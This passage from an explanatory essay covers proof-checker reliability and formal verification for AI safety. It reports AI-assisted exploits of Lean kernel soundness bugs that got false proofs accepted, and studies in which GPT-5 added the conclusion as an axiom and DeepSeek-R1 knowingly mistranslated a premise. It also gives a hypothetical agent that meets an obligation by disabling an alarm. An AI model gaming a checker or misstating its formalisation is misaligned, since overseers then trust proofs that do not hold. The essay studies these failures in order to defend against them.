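In the summer of 2026, several people used AI systems to find errors in Lean's kernel. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but only if the program ran in the same process. A release on 22 July fixed the error. Its notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), point out that such a program already had cruder ways to get bad proofs accepted. The error did not affect Comparator, because Comparator keeps untrusted code away from the kernel.

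On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, we always reach 1. Mathematicians have worked on it for nearly a century. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it, but it depended on an error in the kernel.

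According to the Lean project's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and the corrected version, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), came out the same day. The flaw was in the kernel's code and did not affect Lean's logic. The kernel had failed to check certain arguments in one kind of type definition, so it could accept an argument of the wrong type. Lean's front end, which processes what people write, does check these arguments. The error was therefore hard to trigger by accident, since it required a program that passed a definition directly to the kernel.

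Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Nanoda did not have the error in Lean's kernel, but the old version had an unrelated error, in which it failed to verify a type name elsewhere in a proof. The disproof combined the two errors, so that the old nanoda examined and wrongly accepted the expression that Lean's kernel never examined. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda error, and it was fixed a week before the Lean error was reported. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that both errors surfaced at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available.

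More errors followed in August. The notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on 10 August, list five soundness errors, including the two from July. Two of the five affected people who used Comparator without an additional checker such as nanoda. On 21 August, *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) fixed two more in the kernel, along with faults in software on which the kernel relies:

- The kernel stored the results of equality tests in a way that made later answers depend on which questions had come earlier. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found this with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two different proofs that exploited it.
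- The kernel's test for whether something is a proposition could give the wrong answer. Selsam also submitted a proof that exploited this error and that OpenAI's internal models had generated.
- A memory fault in the program that runs compiled Lean code could lead to a proof of a contradiction on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory.
- Older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, gave wrong results in rare cases.

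The release of 14 September, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), fixed three soundness issues that AI adversarial testing had turned up and added further defensive checks.

Other proof assistants have had such errors too. Paulson comments on the Collatz affair in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic, and notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems. The speed at which AI systems find them seems new. If a model can find such bugs when asked, we can't assume that a model under pressure to produce accepted proofs will never do so unasked.

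According to the forum post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, everyone who reviewed the Collatz disproof, including Claude, could see that it was cheating. The post's author is betting that within a year a false proof will survive both AI and human review.

### What a second kernel adds

A second kernel is another program that implements the same logic. Slides from the Lean project (2026) list three besides the official one, which is written in C++: nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself. Anyone can submit a kernel to a public site, the Lean Kernel Arena. If two kernels give different results for a proof, at least one of them probably has an error. Sometimes the difference has another cause. According to the Arena's page on nanoda, the site records every failure of that program as a rejection, including failures unrelated to the proof.

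The errors of 2026 show how much protection this gives in practice:

| Error in the official kernel or its runtime | nanoda | lean4lean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing check behind the Collatz disproof | Not affected, but an old version accepted the disproof because of another error | Affected |
| Equality answers that depend on earlier questions | Rejects both known exploits | Not reported |
| Wrong test for propositions | Accepted the bogus proof as well | Believed not affected |
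| Memory fault in the runtime | Not affected | Not reported |

A second kernel helps most when it shares neither code nor design with the first. The developers of lean4lean had ported the official kernel's treatment of these type definitions, so lean4lean lacked the same check. nanoda was not ported from the official kernel, but it still had the same error in the test for propositions. Using a different programming language helped against the memory fault, because nanoda doesn't run on Lean's runtime.

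How much a second checker helps also depends on whether someone built the proof to exploit kernel errors. If two kernels each miss an accidental error one time in a thousand, and they fail independently, both miss it about once in a million. This calculation doesn't apply when someone knows of an error in each kernel and builds a single proof to exploit both, as in the Collatz disproof. The postmortem still concludes that independent checking works, because the disproof needed two distinct errors and a user with the current version of nanoda would have caught it.

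One could also prove a kernel correct. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) formalises Lean's type theory in Lean and proves parts of the lean4lean kernel correct. This work exposed a soundness bug early on. The later history of lean4lean shows why it matters that the proof is only partial. Even an error-free second kernel can't help if the logic itself is inconsistent. *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that someone who uses an external checker still trusts Lean's logic, the checker's developers and the compiler they used.

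People rely on these tools most for proofs that are too long to read. In 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude had written in about 13 million lines of Lean. The company reports that it contains 29,511 theorems, uses only the three standard axioms, and has passed two external checkers, Comparator and nanoda. Comparator uses Lean's official kernel unless the user adds another, so only nanoda adds a different implementation. Along with reading the statement and its definitions, these are the right checks for this theorem, because mathematicians want to know whether it is true and the proof was not meant to stay within a weaker logic.

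For an encoded logic, the same results would not test the step from line 2 to line 3. The proof of the theorem `isolated` substitutes a nominal, but it is correct in Lean's logic, so every correct kernel for that logic must accept it. The same is true of `collapse`, whose proof misuses a rule. Running more kernels can reveal a problem only if they disagree, and they should all agree on these proofs.

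Switching to a different proof assistant doesn't help either if the encoding stays the same. Isabelle/HOL and Lean have separate kernels, but Benzmüller's shallow embedding admits the same nominals in both.

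## Using these checks for safety-relevant claims

Many safety claims don't need a derivation in any particular logic. For example, whether a controller can overfill a tank is a question about the controller's behaviour, and a proof in a strong host answers it as well as a proof in a weak one. The first step is therefore to determine whether a claim is about a system's behaviour or about what follows in a stated logic.

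### Claims about what a system does

Let S be a formal statement about a mathematical model of some system. A checked proof of S supports a claim about the system itself in four steps:

```
1.  The host proves S.                          the kernel checks this
2.  S is true of the model.                     if the host is sound for statements like S
3.  The informal claim is true of the model.    if S means what the claim means
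4.  The informal claim is true of the system.   if the system behaves like the model
```

No intended logic appears in these lines, so the proof may use excluded middle, the axiom of choice or nominals. In a model of a controller, states serve as possible worlds, and "the controller is in state s" is a nominal. Since properties of states are just sets of states here, a proof may use this one like any other. The same holds if S comes from a temporal logic formula, as specifications often do, because the claim is that the formula is true in one model, regardless of whether a calculus derives it.

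For claims that something bad never happens, line 2 often requires only that the host be consistent. Suppose a computer can calculate each next state of the model and recognise the unsafe ones. If an unsafe state were reachable, some finite run would lead to it, and the host could verify that run by calculation, so a consistent host could not also prove that the unsafe states are unreachable. Claims that something eventually happens, such as "the pump will stop", assert that some number of steps exists, so they need the stronger condition that the host is Σ₁-sound.

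*Many Logics, One Methodology* (Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto, 2026) argues for working with many logics, but accepts that a single well-understood classical foundation may be the most effective choice in many industrial settings.

### When the intended logic matters

Some claims are about derivations. If a software agent acts only on conclusions it derives from its rules, a conclusion that is true in every model but has no derivation never affects what the agent does. To predict what the agent will do, we need a proof about derivations in its rule system.

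Other claims are useful only if the proof supplies something we can run. For example, a classical proof that every alarm has a sequence of commands that makes the plant safe may not provide the commands, which an operator needs. Obtaining them doesn't require a constructive host, since one can write a program that computes the commands and then prove, classically if that is easier, that they always work. Lean helps because it does not compile a definition that relies on choice to produce its result. The axiom report is less useful because it lists `Classical.choice` even if only the correctness proof uses it.

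Finally, a law, contract or company policy may determine how people should reason from its rules. For example, whether an obligation to do A includes an obligation to do A or B depends on the logic of obligation, and observing the system won't settle it. A correct proof in a different logic would not establish what the rules require.

### Two claims about one controller

The following example is invented. A controller runs a pump that fills a tank, and the tank overflows at level 10. At each tick the level rises by 1 if the pump is on and falls by 1 if it is off. The controller then switches the pump off at level 8 or above and on at level 2 or below. In Lean, where `true` means that the pump is on:

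```
def next : Nat × Bool → Nat × Bool
  | (n, pump) =>
    let m := if pump then n + 1 else n - 1
    (m, if m ≥ 8 then false else if m ≤ 2 then true else pump)

inductive Reach : Nat × Bool → Prop where
  | start    : Reach (5, false)
  | step {s} : Reach s → Reach (next s)

theorem no_overflow : ∀ s, Reach s → s.1 < 10 := sorry
```

The first claim, `no_overflow`, is that no unsafe state is reachable. A direct induction on "the level is below 10" fails, because level 9 with the pump on leads to level 10. The proof needs a stronger property: the level is at most 8, and at most 7 while the pump is on. This is true at the start. If the pump is on, the level rises to at most 8, and the pump turns off if the level reaches 8. If the pump is off, the level falls to at most 7 or stays at 0. So every step preserves the property, and the tank never overflows.

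This claim is about behaviour, so a search for nominals would add nothing. The useful checks are on the statement, the kernel and the model:

- Someone reads the statement and definitions. If the line `start` were missing, no state would be reachable, and the theorem would be true of any pump. To rule this out, one can also prove that the model reaches level 8.
- Someone breaks the controller on purpose. If we replace the threshold of 8 by 10, Lean should be able to prove that the tank overflows. If it still proves `no_overflow`, the statement doesn't describe the tank.
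- Comparator checks the proof against the trusted statement, with a second kernel. A failure would be an extra axiom, a changed definition or a rejection by one kernel.
- Engineers compare the model with the real tank. If the sensor reports each level two ticks late, the pump is still running when the tank reaches level 10, and a flawless proof about the model didn't prevent it.

The second claim is that the agent's rule system derives that an action is permitted. Suppose an AI agent supervises the tank and may open a drain only if its rule engine derives permission. The engine has one rule for emergencies and one for maintenance:

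- If the tank is full, draining is permitted.
- If the tank is not full, draining is permitted.

The engine applies a rule only when it has a record that the rule's condition is true. One day the sensor fails, and the engine has no record either way. A shallow encoding with Lean's own connectives still gives permission:

```
theorem may_drain (full mayDrain : Prop)
    (r1 : full → mayDrain) (r2 : ¬full → mayDrain) : mayDrain :=
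  (Classical.em full).elim r1 r2
```

Lean correctly accepts this, since the tank is either full or not. But the engine has no rule for reasoning by cases, so it derives nothing and the drain stays shut. An emergency plan that relied on this theorem would fail. The axiom report would look normal, and a second kernel would accept the proof too.

A deep embedding represents the engine's derivations instead:

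```
inductive Fact where
  | full | notFull | mayDrain

inductive Derives (known : List Fact) : Fact → Prop where
  | fact {a} : a ∈ known → Derives known a
  | r1 : Derives known .full → Derives known .mayDrain
  | r2 : Derives known .notFull → Derives known .mayDrain
```

Now `Derives [] .mayDrain` is false. With no recorded facts, nothing derives `full` or `notFull`, so neither rule applies. If the engine records that the tank is full, a two-step derivation exists.

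For this claim, someone has to compare each constructor of `Derives` with the engine's code. An extra rule can make a false claim of permission provable, and omitting `r2` would make it possible to prove in Lean the false claim that the engine never permits draining a tank known not to be full. The simplest further check is to write out the derivation and give it to the engine. The check fails if the engine rejects any step. Even if the engine accepts every step, it might stop searching before it finds the derivation itself, so showing that it can derive the conclusion doesn't guarantee that it will do so in time.

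The two claims are also independent, because the rules may permit an action that leads to an unsafe state or forbid a safe action.

### LogiKEy and the logic of obligation

Realistic rules also contain obligations and exceptions, and logicians have developed many deontic logics, which are logics of obligation and permission. LogiKEy is a method for working with such logics in a proof assistant, usually Isabelle/HOL. Benzmüller and others have used it for ethical and legal reasoning as well as for metaphysics. It treats the choice of logic as part of the design and arranges a project in layers:

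| Layer | Content | In the tank example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Host logic | Classical higher-order logic |
| L1 | Embedded logic | A logic of obligation |
| L2 | Theory of the domain | The rules for pump and drain |
| L3 | Application | May the agent open the drain now? |

Every layer is inside one host, so the host's provers and model finders work on all of them. For example, a model finder can show that a set of rules is consistent. Users can also revise the logic at L1 when its consequences look wrong.

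Standard deontic logic shows why they might want to. It reads □ as "it is obligatory that", written O, and adds to K the axiom that whatever is obligatory is permitted. Permission, written P, abbreviates ¬O¬. The logic contains a derivation that Alf Ross objected to in 1941:

```
1.  φ ⊃ (φ ∨ ψ)           tautology
2.  O(φ ⊃ (φ ∨ ψ))        from 1 by necessitation
3.  Oφ ⊃ O(φ ∨ ψ)         from 2 by distribution
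```

If the agent ought to open the drain, it follows that the agent ought to open the drain or disable the alarm. It doesn't follow that disabling the alarm is permitted. But an agent that treats each obligation as met once it has made the required statement true could meet the second obligation by disabling the alarm. Whoever writes the rules has to decide whether line 3 should follow from them.

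Faults in an encoding can be worse. The faulty rule `nec` from the earlier section proves A ⊃ OA, so whatever happens is obligatory. With the axiom that whatever is obligatory is permitted, it follows that everything the agent does is permitted. Nominals can also matter when a rule covers every proposition. For example, a policy might say that everything is either expressly permitted or forbidden. A shallow embedding would apply that policy to the nominal "being world w", which the drafters can't have had in mind.

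According to Benzmüller and colleagues, many of the logics embedded in LogiKEy have pen-and-paper proofs of soundness and completeness, while machine-checked faithfulness proofs so far cover propositional and first-order modal logic. The pen-and-paper proofs deserve some caution, because one of the articles cited for them, by Benzmüller and Paulson in 2013, contains a theorem that lacked a necessary condition. A user with a different deontic logic should therefore look for the proof that covers it and check that the proof's language includes every quantifier in the rules.

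### Does the statement match the claim?

Both tank claims depend on statement fidelity, which is whether the formal statement means the same as the informal claim. An overlooked library convention can make the two differ. Benzmüller and colleagues give the example of libraries that define 1/0 as 0 because this simplifies proofs, and they worry that future users, including AI systems, will inherit such conventions without noticing. Suppose a safety rule limits a tank's average inflow, which is volume divided by time. If the time is zero, the formal average is 0, so the rule counts as satisfied.

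When an AI model writes both the statement and the proof, it could also choose a statement that is easy to prove. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems. Each problem gives premises in English and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain. The model writes the premises as Lean axioms and tries to prove the conclusion or its negation. In some runs the researchers told the model which answer to prove, and in others they also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

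The researchers found no systematic gaming when one model did everything in a single pass. Between 87 and 99 per cent of the outputs compiled. When the models were free to choose, 94 to 98 per cent of their "true" and "false" answers were correct, and they often reported "uncertain" instead of forcing a proof. The researchers also had an AI judge classify 124 wrong answers with accepted proofs, and it rated the translation faithful in 95. The hint raised the share of unfaithful translations among the errors from 16 to 35 per cent, but these shares represent only 12 and 17 cases.

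Splitting the work between two calls made things worse. The first call wrote the axioms and the theorem, and the second had to prove the theorem without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, it assumed the conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this, but it mistranslated premises in the first call. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, failed to find a proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then reported "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 noted in its reasoning that translating the premise as the conclusion would make the theorem trivial, but translated it that way anyway.

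A program that compares the two stages catches GPT-5's added axioms but not DeepSeek-R1's bad translation, which is consistent across both stages and which the AI judge also missed. The absence of systematic gaming is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, since correct answers may also rest on bad translations. Kim and colleagues tested only two models, both since superseded, on short problems. Their second stage also had no way to send back a bad formalisation, which may have made added axioms more likely.

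A translator can be unfaithful without any intention to game, by repairing what it reads. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and used GPT-5.2 to make a false version of each. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and a separate prover tried to prove or refute each result:

| Informal step | Lean statement proved | Lean statement refuted |
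| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | As it should be | The translator introduced an error |
| Corrupted | The translator silently corrected an error | As it should be |

The four systems trained for translation silently corrected many errors. Goedel, which did best on correct steps, corrected the most on the three harder sets of problems. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected fewer. In one case, a false step about a number x with 3ˣ = 5 became provable because the translator, Kimina, made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, so anything follows from it. Kimina had made x a real number when given the correct version of the step.

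Silent correction is especially dangerous in a safety review, where the point is to find false claims. If a designer wrongly claims that the pump switches off in time, a translator that repairs the claim produces a correct proof about a safer design than the one under review.

The benchmark has the advantage of not relying on an AI judge's opinion of each translation. AI judges did assess the corruptions, and found 97.8 per cent of them effective. Human annotators agreed with one of these judges on 95.9 per cent of a sample of 219. But the method gives only a lower bound on unfaithfulness. A translator that wrote 0 = 0 for every correct step and 0 = 1 for every false one would get a perfect score. The method also misses errors when the prover can neither prove nor refute a statement.

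*ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, combines an axiom check, a search for banned tactics, a search for counterexamples and a score for how well each formal statement matches its informal source. The paper applies the axiom check to 635 proofs from two AI provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B. None contained `sorry`, and only 11 failed the stricter version of the check, all because they used native evaluation. Yet on one set of DeepSeek's problems, the matching score flagged 15.2 per cent of the statements. The score measures textual similarity, which is a crude guide to logical meaning. The overall rate is close to one from expert annotation, but the two methods may have flagged different statements. The audit also found that the "proofs" released for a third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, on the same benchmark were only the problem statements with `sorry` in place of a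 proof.

Problem statements often contain errors. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports 4,833 findings from automatic checks of five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants. Of these, 398 are mechanically confirmed, for example by a counterexample or a proof that the theorem is vacuous. These benchmarks were published for others to rely on, so we should expect errors to be at least as common in a specification written for a single project.

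Ren (2026) acknowledges this gap in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, which describes a system that answers questions about tables. The system marks an answer as verified only if Lean accepts a proof that starts from values a trusted tool has read. With formal goals prepared in advance, it answered all 120 test questions correctly, against 95 per cent for the same model and tools without Lean. When an AI model wrote the goals, Claude Sonnet mistranslated four questions (3.3 per cent) and Claude Opus two (1.7 per cent). Ren lists what the guarantee doesn't cover, including the translation of the question, wrong axioms about what the table entries mean, and some corruption of the data. This is a small test by a single author, but a similar list could be useful alongside a safety claim.

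### Formal guarantees and their critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes combining a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that produces an auditable proof. The British research agency ARIA has a programme in this tradition. In its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann argues that AI agents now write software faster than people can verify it, but that AI can also make verification much cheaper. She points to seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

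Her plan for physical systems uses certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check, and whose existence implies the desired property. The stronger property in the proof about the tank works this way, because someone has to think of it, but checking that each step preserves it is routine. AI can search for a certificate, and a small trusted program can check it. Dalrymple, in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), adds that a proof checker is much harder for AI systems to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The kernel errors of 2026 show that gaming a proof checker is still possible, but fixes followed quickly, whereas no fix can make a test suite cover infinitely many cases.

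Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that advocates of formal verification claim too much, though he likes the method and wants it used alongside others. Even small language models have billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle, and proofs that treat their rounded arithmetic as exact don't apply to them. He also argues that a proof relative to a world model still leaves someone to show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, or asking what could go wrong. He criticizes a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, because this would require far more biology than anyone knows.

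A proponent commenting on the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* responds to the objection about size by saying that we don't need to verify arbitrary software, because we can design systems to be verifiable. This is a good answer for the pump controller and seL4. It is less convincing for a general-purpose AI model, because nobody has shown how to build something equally capable that is easy to verify. Ammann's programme partly avoids this difficulty by verifying what AI systems produce, starting with cybersecurity. For physical systems, it also envisions a monitor and a backup controller around the main controller.

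The two sides disagree about the world model less than their slogans suggest. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and one part of the programme aims to help people audit these. The two approaches complement each other in the tank example. Threat modelling leads engineers to consider a late sensor, which the original proof would never have led them to do. Once they add the delay to the model, attempting a proof shows how much delay the controller can tolerate. For software that runs on well-understood hardware, the model can be close enough to reality for the proof to provide most of the assurance. The critics are right that this isn't possible for effects on human biology.

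The programme will also face the encoding problem. It aims for a common foundation in which users can express many modelling languages, from differential equations to Petri nets, and each language needs a faithful encoding. Most of the resulting claims will be about behaviour, so the encoding must give each model the right meaning, but proofs needn't stay within the modelling language.

Ammann hopes that regulators will accept proofs in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. None of the studies and proposals discussed above reports a deployed safety case that included an audit of a logical encoding, but some may exist, since companies often keep safety cases private.

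### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that can make later ones unnecessary. Claims about behaviour skip steps 5 and 6.

| Step | What it leaves uncovered |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Decide whether the claim is about behaviour, derivations, a procedure someone must run, or rules with a fixed logic | Whether the claim is true |
| 2. Have a person read the statement and every definition behind it, including the encoding | Library conventions and subtle mismatches that the reader overlooks |
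| 3. Test the statement: show that its assumptions can be true together, then break the system and try to refute the claim | Errors that none of the tests touch |
| 4. Fix the statement and run Comparator with a second kernel | A wrong statement, a faulty encoding, and errors that the kernels share |
| 5. Find a proof that the encoding is faithful for the exact language and axioms in use | Formulas and axioms outside that proof's scope |
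| 6. If there is no such proof, replay the derivation in a small checker for the intended logic, or at least search the host proof for terms from outside the language | After a replay, whether this is the right logic; after a search alone, also faulty rules such as `nec` |
| 7. Compare the model or rules with the deployed system, and monitor it in use | Conditions that nobody anticipated |

When a claim is about derivations and the proof uses a deep embedding such as `Derives`, step 5 mostly consists of comparing the embedding's constructors with the rules of the intended logic. The host logic can be classical for claims about a procedure, as long as the program itself runs.

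Later changes don't always require repeating the whole sequence. A new proof of the same statement requires repeating step 4, and also step 6 if the first proof needed it. A new axiom or a change to the encoding requires starting again from step 2, because an old faithfulness proof may no longer apply. If only the deployed software changes, the old proof remains correct, but step 7 must be repeated to show that the proof still applies to the system in use.
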